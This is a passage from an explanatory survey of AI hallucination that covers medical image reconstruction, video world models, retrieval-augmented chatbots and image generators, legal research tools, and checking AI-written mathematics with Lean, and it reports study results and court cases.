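But some of this reversal follows from the method. Restoring part of the intact run moves the network towards the answer it gave on that run, which for these questions was wrong. The same thing would happen if the encoder had never encoded the empty space beside the plate. A probe could help show whether it did. If the probe could read "no fork" from the activations while the model answered "yes", the evidence would have reached the activations but been outweighed by expectation.

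### What the scanner doesn't measure

A photograph of a table normally shows whether there is a fork on it. Measurements from medical scanners often leave more uncertainty about what is there. An MRI machine takes its measurements one after another, so fewer measurements mean a shorter scan, and a weaker CT signal exposes the patient to less radiation. Developers train networks to turn these reduced measurements into a complete image. Such a network has better evidential grounding than any chatbot, since its input comes from the body of the patient it depicts. This physical link also gives it a good claim to referential grounding.

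Suppose a scanner measures the total brightness of each row and each column of a two-by-two-pixel image, and all four totals are 10. The table shows three images that fit these totals.

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual patient | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Typical of the training images | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even grey | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Any image with t in the top-left and bottom-right corners and 10 − t in the other two would also fit the measurements. A network that has mostly learned from images like the one in the middle row will probably produce that one. That image matches every measurement, but all its pixels are wrong. One more measurement would prevent the error. In the actual patient, the diagonal from top left to bottom right adds up to 16, so 2t = 16 and t must be 8.

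Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, turned this idea into a general analysis. Let x be the true image, H the matrix that converts an image into measurements, and H⁺ its pseudoinverse, which converts measurements back into the simplest image that fits them. Then

x = H⁺Hx + (I − H⁺H)x

where I is the matrix that leaves an image unchanged. The first term is the part of the image that the measurements determine, and the second is the part that they miss, known as the null component. For the patient above, the two parts are (5, 5, 5, 5) and (3, −3, −3, 3). The second adds nothing to any row or column total, so the scanner can't detect it. The network supplied (−3, 3, 3, −3) instead. Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination in the null space as the difference between the null component that a method produces and the true one.

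This separates invention from other faults. In one of their simulated brain scans, the same false structure appeared with all three methods they compared. It came from an error they had added to the measurements, so it didn't count as a hallucination.

They kept a third of each scan's measurements and trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains. They then tested it on 69 similar images and on 69 images from a study of children with epilepsy, which were made on different scanners. The other two methods used no training images. The table gives each method's median similarity to the true image in the regions where that method hallucinated most. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

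| Method | Adult brains | Children's brains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on abrupt changes in brightness | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Untrained network fitted to each scan | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The trained network clearly outperformed the other two methods only when the patients resembled those in its training images. In one child's scan, it also drew distinct false structures that the other methods didn't produce. The proportion of measurements was the same throughout, so the difference came from how well the training images could substitute for the missing measurements. These were simulations of a simplified scanner, and each method was scored on its own worst regions rather than on the same part of the brain, so small differences in scores are hard to interpret.

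### Could a better network avoid the guess?

No network can recover what the measurements leave open, because two different patients may produce the same measurements. Let x and x′ be two images that both fit, and z whatever the network produces. The distances between them must satisfy

‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖

so z is at least half of ‖x − x′‖ away from one of them. In the example, the patient and the typical training image differ by 6 in every pixel. Even grey is the safest answer, since it is never more than 3 out for either of them. But if real anatomy never looks evenly grey, a network that has to produce realistic images must choose one of the others and risk being 6 out.

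In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove more general results of this kind. They consider all the realistic images that could have produced a given set of measurements, allowing for noise. The greatest difference between any two of these images limits how large a false detail can be in a reconstruction that is realistic and fits the measurements. Some false details smaller than this limit are unavoidable if a method's output hardly changes when the measurements change slightly, or if the method always returns nearly the same image for the same measurements. A method can avoid the second condition by returning a wide range of possible images, which is perhaps the closest equivalent in image reconstruction to "I don't know".

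Two medical reviews describe the same risk in practice. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* states that a network may add or remove realistic details when several solutions are plausible, and that the risk grows as scans get faster. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that networks may invent structures or suppress subtle real ones, particularly at very low doses. Noise, like missing measurements, increases the number of images that could fit the data.

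It is less clear how much this harms patients. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists to look for significant cancer in the scans of 120 men. The researchers discarded some of the original measurements to imitate scans three and six times as fast, then reconstructed the images with a network trained at another hospital. They scored the radiologists by how often a patient with cancer received a higher suspicion rating than one without. The average score was 0.86 for the full scans, 0.82 at three times the speed and 0.80 at six times.

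The decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but only 25 of the men had significant cancer, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss. When the radiologists could also consult another type of MRI scan, which the researchers hadn't accelerated, the scores were closer together, at 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85.

The study by van Lohuizen and colleagues is also only a partial test of invented detail. For the threefold speed-up, they kept one of three repeated measurements, which adds noise but leaves no new gaps in the data. Only the sixfold version left out further measurements. They also didn't count false structures. Their most telling result may be that the radiologists rated the threefold images as sharper than the full scans, even though they detected cancer no better, and perhaps slightly worse, with them.

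Iagaru and colleagues cite a brain MRI study that found a similar contrast. With an accelerated commercial system, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated scan sequences. A few of these artifacts could have been mistaken for disease, though not every artifact is an invented structure.

### Learning what actions do

Anandkumar's complaint that models know theories of tennis but can't play it implied that they should learn from action. Some video models come closer to this than chatbots do. Developers train them on video paired with a record of what an agent did at each moment, such as how it moved a robot arm, and they learn to predict the next frames from the previous frames and the chosen action. This training gives them some sensorimotor grounding, and the frames they start from provide evidence about the scene. Engineers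 call the whole system a world model, but elsewhere the term means a representation inside a network.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, released MMBench2, a dataset for studying these systems. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. The recordings include experts, people playing freely and programs acting at random. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

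The model encodes each frame as a compact code, predicts the next code from the action, and decodes it into a picture. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of hallucination. In the first, perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the frame it was given, such as by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. In the second, it ignores the action and shows a plausible future that would look the same whatever the agent did. In the third, the prediction drifts into something physically impossible, such as the ball in a game of Pong jumping back into play after a point.

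They argue that all three have one cause, which is that the training data contain too few examples of the situation. As evidence, they computed three signals from inside the model. The simplest decodes a predicted code into a picture, encodes it again and measures the change:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

Here ẑ is the predicted code. If the picture decoded from it is unlike anything the encoder has learned, encoding that picture again tends to give a different code. The second signal tracks how much the prediction changes during the last denoising steps, similar to what Aithal and colleagues did for still images. The third compares predictions made from different random noise. On about 9,000 unseen clips from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how wrong the prediction was.

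These signals predict failure well, but they don't directly measure how much data the model had seen. The number of training frames for a task is a crude direct measure, and it was hardly better than chance at identifying tasks with impossible scenes, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94, but the amount of movement in the scene scored 0.93 by itself. The failures may therefore have been predictable in large part because fast scenes are hard.

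### More data where the model was likely to fail

Changing the data is a better test than correlation. Tasks with long recordings had dominated the model's earlier training. Hansen and Wang first trained it further with equal weight on every task and no new recordings. Its predictions improved, and it became more sensitive to actions.

For the ten unseen tasks, they then used the first signal to choose actions whose results the model would probably predict badly, carried them out in the simulator, and trained the model on 50 recordings per task. For comparison, they trained other copies on 50 recordings from other sources. The prediction score below compares the model with simply repeating the last frame, so a negative score means the model did worse than a still picture. The planning score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a program performed the tasks when it used the model to plan.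 Acting at random scored 0.12.

| New recordings | Prediction (decibels) | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen where failure was likely | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from having any recordings of the new tasks. Recordings chosen where the model was likely to fail improved prediction by only 0.3 decibels more than recordings of random actions. The choice mattered more for planning. Training on the chosen recordings gave about 90% of the planning score achieved with expert or human recordings, though these scores come from only three attempts per task. Random actions improved prediction but left planning slightly worse than with no new data, perhaps because they seldom reach the situations that matter for completing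 a task.

The main obstacle in the new tasks was perception. When Hansen and Wang left the encoder and decoder unchanged and trained only the predictor on random actions, the score stayed at −11.3. An encoder and decoder from Wan 2.1, a general video generator trained on far more data, reproduced frames from the unseen tasks well without further training. They scored 36.6 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, against 17.3 for the original model, which means their squared error was roughly 85 times smaller. This result supports the claim about coverage, at least for perceptual hallucination, and suggests that the missing data don't have to come from the task itself.

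Hansen and Wang still go further than their results when they call hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue". They didn't compare models of different sizes trained on the same data, so a larger or better-designed model might hallucinate less without new recordings. They also acknowledge that their findings may not apply to much bigger models or to real robots.

### Too little evidence, or the wrong kind of grounding?

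One reading of these results is that evidence prevents errors only where it determines the answer. Reconstruction fits this reading well. In the four-pixel example, row and column totals leave a range of possible images, and one more total narrows that range to one.

The other cases fit less well. A clear photograph shows whether there is a fork on the table, and the first frame of a maze shows where the walls are, but models got both wrong. So the reading also requires that training has equipped the system to extract the evidence and give it enough weight. That is plausible, given that new training data repaired the model's perception of unfamiliar tasks. But saying that a model had the evidence and didn't use it could excuse any failure, so researchers have to check this condition separately, for example by removing the evidence to see whether the answer changes, or by probing the network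 for the information it supposedly didn't use.

A defender of the grounding argument can respond to these results by pointing out that pictures, scanner readings and records of actions all reach the network as numbers, just as text does. On this view, the systems still make things up because they have received more data but not the kind of grounding the argument meant.

A missing kind of grounding can't explain the errors in reconstruction. The limit on accuracy applies to anyone who has only the measurements, even a neurosurgeon who has held a human brain. The neurosurgeon might guess better, or know when not to guess, but couldn't recover the null component. Missing grounding could still explain the fork and the maze, but this explanation yields no prediction unless the defender says what kind of grounding is missing.

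When a network acts and learns from the consequences, its actions affect what it learns only through the data they produce. If one copy of a network learned while controlling a robot and another trained on the same frames and actions in the same order, with the same random choices, they would end up identical. Acting could still help by producing more informative data, but the benefit would then come from better coverage. In the MMBench2 experiment, recordings of people playing improved the model's predictions more than recordings of actions chosen using the model's own signals. A model therefore doesn't seem to need to choose its own experience, although the human recordings may have covered more situations.

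A fairer version of the defender's claim is that a network needs to learn how actions and perceptions go together. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same video and captions, giving only one of them the record of actions, and then asking both questions about unfamiliar pictures that clearly settle the answer. If the copy with the record invented fewer objects without missing more real ones, that would support the claim. If the copy without the record learned to answer such questions as reliably as people do, the claim would be false for this kind of grounding. The claim would also be seriously weakened if both copies kept making errors at the same rate, because the record would have made no difference.

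## Does retrieval reduce errors in text and images alike?

Retrieval means fetching documents or reference pictures and giving them to a model before it produces its output. Developers use it mainly to prevent factual errors, but researchers can also use it to test whether a lack of evidence causes errors in both text and images.

### Searching for a bridge

Suppose a village has a little-known stone bridge, Mill Bridge, with five arches. A user asks a chatbot to describe it, then asks an image generator for a picture of a woman resting her hand on its parapet. If bridges of this size more often have three arches, both systems will probably give it three when they work from the prompt alone.

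In text retrieval, a program turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every passage in a collection. It then scores each passage against the question, commonly by

sim(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the embedding of the question and d that of the passage. The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The program adds the best few passages to the prompt, and the language model draws its answer from P(answer | question, passages) instead of P(answer | question). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to answering with the book open. Chatbots that search the web work in much the same way, except that the language model writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results.

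Retrieval for image generation has an extra step, because the system must work out which pictures to retrieve. *ImageRAG* (2025) describes a method in which a generator first draws a picture from the prompt alone. A vision-language model compares the picture with the prompt and identifies what is missing. A program then fetches pictures of the missing things, and the generator uses them as references for a new attempt. This improved pictures of rare things with all three generators tested.

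Newer systems usually search before they draw anything. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, write the process as

(p̂, I_ref) = π(p; W), then image = G(p̂, I_ref)

Here p is the user's prompt and W is the web. The agent π, a model that can use search tools, returns a rewritten prompt p̂ and a set of reference pictures I_ref, and the generator G uses both to make the image. The generator can therefore receive evidence as text or pictures. For Mill Bridge, the agent could write "five arches" into the prompt, attach a photograph, or do both.

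### Three ways for a search to fail

The search may find nothing. Ask Practical Law AI, a tool for lawyers, searches only articles by its publisher's own legal staff, and it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions from Magesh and colleagues. An empty search is fairly safe if the tool reports that it found nothing, but image generators normally draw something anyway. This could happen with a newly launched product, since Li and colleagues note that pictures of it may not have reached search engines yet.

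Retrieval may also return the wrong material. Magesh and colleagues asked another legal tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It gave a real case, Luther v. Locke, decided by a different judge. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. Similarly, an image model's search for a football club's new shirt may return last season's.

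Finally, the model may have the right evidence and misuse it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave the researchers an answer in which the Supreme Court had established a rule in Robers v. United States, when the court had held the opposite. For images, *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the search found the correct details of several characters but the generator still drew them wrongly.

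All three could happen at Mill Bridge:

| Failure | Description | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | No page gives the number of arches, so the chatbot guesses three | No photograph is online, so the generator draws three |
| Wrong thing found | The page is about another Mill Bridge | The photograph shows another Mill Bridge |
| Right thing misused | The page explains that five arches replaced an earlier three, and the chatbot writes "three" | The photograph shows five arches, and the generator draws four |

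Images have a further problem, which *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the copy effect. A retrieved photograph contains more than the user wanted, and a generator may reproduce the background, lighting and framing along with the bridge. If the photograph shows a delivery van crossing the bridge, the van may appear in the new picture too.

### What lawyers got from retrieval

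Legal publishers have marketed retrieval as a way to eliminate invented precedents. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't later select the ones the tools answered badly.

The test included 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 about particular courts or changes in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April, and Westlaw's tool in late May. They graded the answers by hand. The last column of the table below leaves out incomplete answers.

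| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but only because Ask Practical Law AI answered so few questions. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make at least one mistake.

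The hallucination figures include both false claims and claims that the cited source doesn't support. For instance, the US Constitution does protect a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cited Miranda v. Arizona for it would count as a hallucination, because that case is about police questioning. LexisNexis's slogan could be accurate only in the much narrower sense that its links lead to real documents, such as Luther v. Locke.

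All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which was given no documents, but this comparison is a weak test of retrieval. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to guess more, and the commercial tools may differ from it in other ways. When the Westlaw and Practical Law tools responded, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The results also apply to products as they were in 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

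### The same models with search on and off

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison by testing two models with and without web search. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, and the models had to cite sources for their claims. A separate system looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could, and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. For programming questions, it checked instead whether the answer used software packages or functions that don't exist.

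The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, or of whole answers in the case of programming.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

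Search cut the average error rate by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude Opus 4.5. The error rate rose for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming. These increases are small enough to be chance, but search had no visible benefit in either case.

The rates without search overstate how often the models said something false. A model working from memory has to recall both a fact and a document that contains it, and a true claim still counts as a failure if the model cites the wrong document. Fan and colleagues also chose difficult questions, and both companies have since released newer models.

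The results for research papers list bad references and unsupported content separately. A claim failed if it had either fault, so subtracting the claims with bad references from all failed claims leaves those that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Share of claims about research papers | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference wrong or nonexistent | 28% | 6% | 39% | 7% |
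| Reference real, claim unsupported | 47% | 46% | 45% | 23% |
| No fault found | 25% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

Search got rid of most bad references for both models. But for GPT-5.2, the share of claims that cited a real source but went beyond what it supported hardly changed, and was still nearly half of all claims. These errors are harder for a user to catch than bad references, because the link works and the title looks right.

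Part of the reason may be the file format of the sources. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model could therefore find a paper but get little information about its contents. The researchers also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often, so Claude may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read.

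Irrelevant evidence can make a model hallucinate more. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) reports that attaching randomly chosen citations to false claims raised the hallucination rate from 35% to 53% for Mistral-7B and from 24% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini. Both are small, older models, but the result suggests that retrieval works when the evidence is relevant and the model uses it properly, not simply because the input is longer. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that search the web to find errors in existing text.

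### Image generators that search the web

Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, also known as Gemini 3 Pro Image, can retrieve data through Google Search in response to a prompt, according to the company's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*. *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, also from Google, gives the example of an infographic that shows live weather. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3 Pro Image*, recommends the generator for "factual data visualizations".

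An image model needs facts to draw a weather chart, but to draw Mill Bridge it also needs information about how the bridge looks. Feng and colleagues report that Nano Banana Pro searched only for text when they tested it. They built a search agent, Gen-Searcher, that fetches text and pictures, and tried it with three image generators on 630 prompts that require outside knowledge. The model GPT-4.1 graded the pictures against references. The table shows scores out of 100, without and with the agent, for the science and general knowledge prompts.

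| Generator | Correct appearance | Correct lettering | Match to prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 6.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 47.5 → 65.1 | 56.8 → 55.4 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 14.5 → 36.4 | 26.2 → 43.5 | 64.5 → 75.8 | 65.7 → 61.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 39.5 → 45.1 | 49.3 → 49.3 | 86.2 → 86.6 | 70.9 → 64.8 |

Appearance scores rose with all three generators. Nano Banana Pro's lettering score didn't change, perhaps because its own search already supplied the words. Aesthetics got slightly worse with all three, and Feng and colleagues suggest that combining several references makes it harder to compose a pleasing picture.

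One of these comparisons doesn't fully isolate the effect of retrieval, because the researchers switched from Qwen-Image to a related editing model when they supplied reference pictures. They also wrote the test for their own agent. But Li and colleagues, a different group, have since tested Gen-Searcher on their own prompts and found that it helped there too.

Their test, Savanna, has 500 prompts about things that had just appeared in the news in July 2026, such as new cars, costumes and packaging. They kept a subject only if at least half of its image search results showed something other than the subject. The table gives results for one generator, Nano Banana Pro, with references from different sources. The picture score depends mainly on whether the subject looks right.

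| Source of references | Prompts with correct references | Picture score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro's built-in search | Not measured | 26.1 |
| Unify-Agent | 23.2% | 31.6 |
| Gen-Searcher | 43.5% | 47.3 |
| SCOPE, using GPT-6 Astra | 51.5% | 47.6 |
| Ranger | 67.2% | 58.9 |

The generator was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the references and the rewritten prompts. This is good evidence that many errors of appearance happen because the generator hasn't seen the subject. But having a search tool isn't enough. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored only 26.4 with its built-in search on, and even an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, found a correct reference only about half the time.

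Li and colleagues' Ranger did better when it read about the subject before looking for pictures of it and compared each picture with its source page. It could also crop a picture to just the subject. On 102 prompts where it did this, cropping raised Nano Banana Pro's score for the subject by 3.8 points. The gain is modest, but it supports Wang and colleagues' view that extra detail in a reference can spoil the result.

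Wang and colleagues measured the effect of searching on every prompt and found that it can also make pictures worse. For subjects the generator Qwen-Image-2 drew badly without searching, searching raised its score from 37.2 to 45.3 when the prompt mainly called for reference pictures and from 22.9 to 32.1 when it mainly called for facts. For prompts it already handled well, searching lowered the score from 70.7 to 60.4. Two other generators showed the same pattern.

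Some of that fall may come from how they chose the familiar prompts. They picked ones that generators had done well on, and a second attempt at such a set tends to score lower. Selective searching appeared to solve the problem, scoring 76.5 on the familiar prompts. But this method kept the better of two pictures, one made with search and one without, which would raise the score even if searching did nothing.

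### Five arches and six fingers

Suppose both searches for Mill Bridge succeed. The chatbot gets a page of local history that gives the number of arches, and the generator gets a clear photograph taken from the riverbank. Each can now replace three arches with five. The two errors had the same cause, a lack of evidence about this bridge, and they have the same remedy. One photograph could correct both, since many chatbots accept pictures.

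However, the woman in the picture has six fingers on the hand resting on the parapet. The photograph makes the model much more likely to draw five arches, but it contains no information about her hand. Searching for her wouldn't help either, because she doesn't exist. Poor coordination between distant parts of the picture is a more likely cause of the extra finger.

An image generator can draw the wrong number of arches on a bridge because it doesn't know the number and guesses badly, or because it miscounts. Fu and colleagues found that generators trained only on pictures with the right number of objects still miscounted them. A generator given a perfect photograph of Mill Bridge might therefore still draw the wrong number of arches, and nobody could tell from the image which cause was responsible. Retrieval helps to separate the two causes, because a reference should correct a bad guess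 but may do little about miscounting.

The user could also supply a photograph of a hand on a wall, which might well correct the fingers. But the generator was already trained on many pictures of hands, so the photograph would mostly serve as something to copy, and the benefit might disappear if the woman had to hold the parapet differently. Researchers could test this by generating the scene many times with no reference, with a photograph of the bridge, with a photograph of a hand in the same position and with one of a hand in another position, then counting the arches and fingers in each picture. If the photograph of the bridge corrected only the arches, and a photograph of a hand helped only when the generator could copy its position, a lack of evidence would explain the errors in the arches but not those in the fingers. If a photograph of a hand in either position corrected the fingers,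 the grounding argument would be much stronger.

No experiment described here counted fingers with and without retrieval. Feng and colleagues' aesthetics scores are a poor substitute because they cover composition and colour, and a picture of a hand with six fingers could score well on both. Wang and colleagues' score for physical plausibility is closer because it includes anatomy. They argue that generators fail on unfamiliar subjects because they lack knowledge rather than drawing ability, and that scores for drawing don't drop much on those subjects.

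Their own figures make this less clear. Qwen-Image scored 73.8 for physical plausibility on familiar prompts but 44.6 on those that needed a search. Its score on a checklist of required details fell further, from 74.8 to 24.8, but the 29-point drop in plausibility is still large. The model that graded the pictures may have marked unfamiliar objects as implausible, or the prompts that needed a search may have asked for more complicated scenes. Generators may also draw bodies and objects less coherently when they lack information about the subject, in which case missing knowledge would contribute to some structural errors as well. Comparing plausibility on the same prompts with and without search would help distinguish these explanations.

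The case for a shared cause is much stronger for errors about facts and appearances. Supplying evidence reduced errors in both text and images, and with a fixed image generator, better references generally gave better pictures. The narrow version of the grounding argument and the compression account both predict this result, but neither explains why image models draw hands with a sixth finger.

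## Which errors can automatic checks and human reviewers catch?

When the judge in the 2023 New York case asked about the six precedents, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that ChatGPT had written the copies too and that they contained further false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

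The copies could not verify the citations because the same generator had produced both. A useful check needs a standard independent of the generator, and any law library could have provided one here. Retrieval supplies evidence before a model answers. A verifier is a program or model that judges the output afterwards, and it can compare the answer with that evidence or with something else. Semantic entropy and trajectory variance are drawn from the generator's own behaviour, so neither is independent of it.

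### From proof to opinion

Formal proof is the strictest standard. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author spells out every step of an argument in full. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

Running a program is a weaker test because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. It immediately exposes a call to a software package that doesn't exist, but a program that sorts three test lists correctly may still fail on an empty one.

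Checking against a source works for many more kinds of claim. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references from biomedical papers this way. They flagged 4,046, or about one in 24,000, because the titles appeared in none of four large databases. When errors are this rare, the check must almost never flag a genuine reference. If it wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand, it would produce about 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every fake.

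Finding a cited source in a database shows only that the source exists. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports how the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 AI errors in court documents. Invented citations made up 53%, which a database search should catch. Another 20% were false quotations, which a program can find by searching the text of the opinion. Most of the rest (26% of the total) misrepresented real cases, and catching those requires understanding the opinion.

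The weakest standard is a model's opinion with no source attached. A second model may have learned the same falsehood as the first, and asking the model that wrote the text is even worse. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

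| Standard | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not be the one the author meant |
| Running the code | The program worked on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on other inputs |
| Comparison with a source | The source exists or, after a closer check, supports the claim | The source itself |
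| A second model's opinion | Another model found no fault | Anything that both models get wrong |

### What Lean checked in OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs. These cover roughly 42% of the main results, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

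OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

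The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is expected, but it is weak evidence that the formalized results are more reliable. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so a random mistake would probably have affected one of those anyway. A better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean's kernel should reject a step that depends on the wrong sign.

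Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the manuscripts are correct or fixable but that some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the results that Lean hasn't checked.

Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean theorem covers only even numbers up to 100. Lean's kernel will accept a correct proof of the narrower claim, and a careless reader may think it proves the broader one.

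OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has a written version and a Lean version, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the two don't match. In one place, the Lean version proves a weaker statement than the written proof makes. In another, the written estimate calls for four additional derivatives and the formal result uses five. The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right.

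The mismatch may not matter much for the theorem itself. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of it, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper needs to know whether Lean checked that lemma or a similar one. Comparing the statements takes much less work than checking a whole proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites Kallel and El Louadi's analysis of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to read were a small fraction of what the kernel had checked.

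Somebody has to read the argument for any result without a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness in research mathematics is hard to establish without experts. Each topic has few experts, and much of the October release is hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

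AI models also make mistakes that reviewers are not used to seeing. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helps run a test of AI on research problems, says in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Scientific American), "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Reviewers learn where people tend to go wrong, but that experience helps less when fluent use of the vocabulary no longer shows that the author understands it.

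Another model can give an opinion on a result in seconds, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that opinion. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results. It called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. That diagnosis might be correct, or the model might object to any short solution to a famous problem. Without a proof or a specific faulty step, the reader can't tell which of the two models is right.

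### Questions, counts and lettering

Programs can check parts of a picture, but they can't certify it the way a proof checker's kernel certifies a proof. Suppose the prompt asks for a woman resting her hand on Mill Bridge beside a sign that reads "WEAK BRIDGE". One kind of verifier turns the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a woman, whether she is touching the bridge and whether there is a sign. A vision-language model answers them, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

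This check catches a woman missing from the image, but it won't catch a sixth finger unless somebody adds a question about fingers, because the prompt doesn't mention them. It also won't catch the wrong number of arches unless the verifier has a photograph or written description of the bridge.

Counting programs, such as Fu and colleagues' fingertip counter, look for each object separately and add up the results. Other programs read the lettering and compare it with the text in the prompt. A common measure is

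character error rate = (S + D + I) / N

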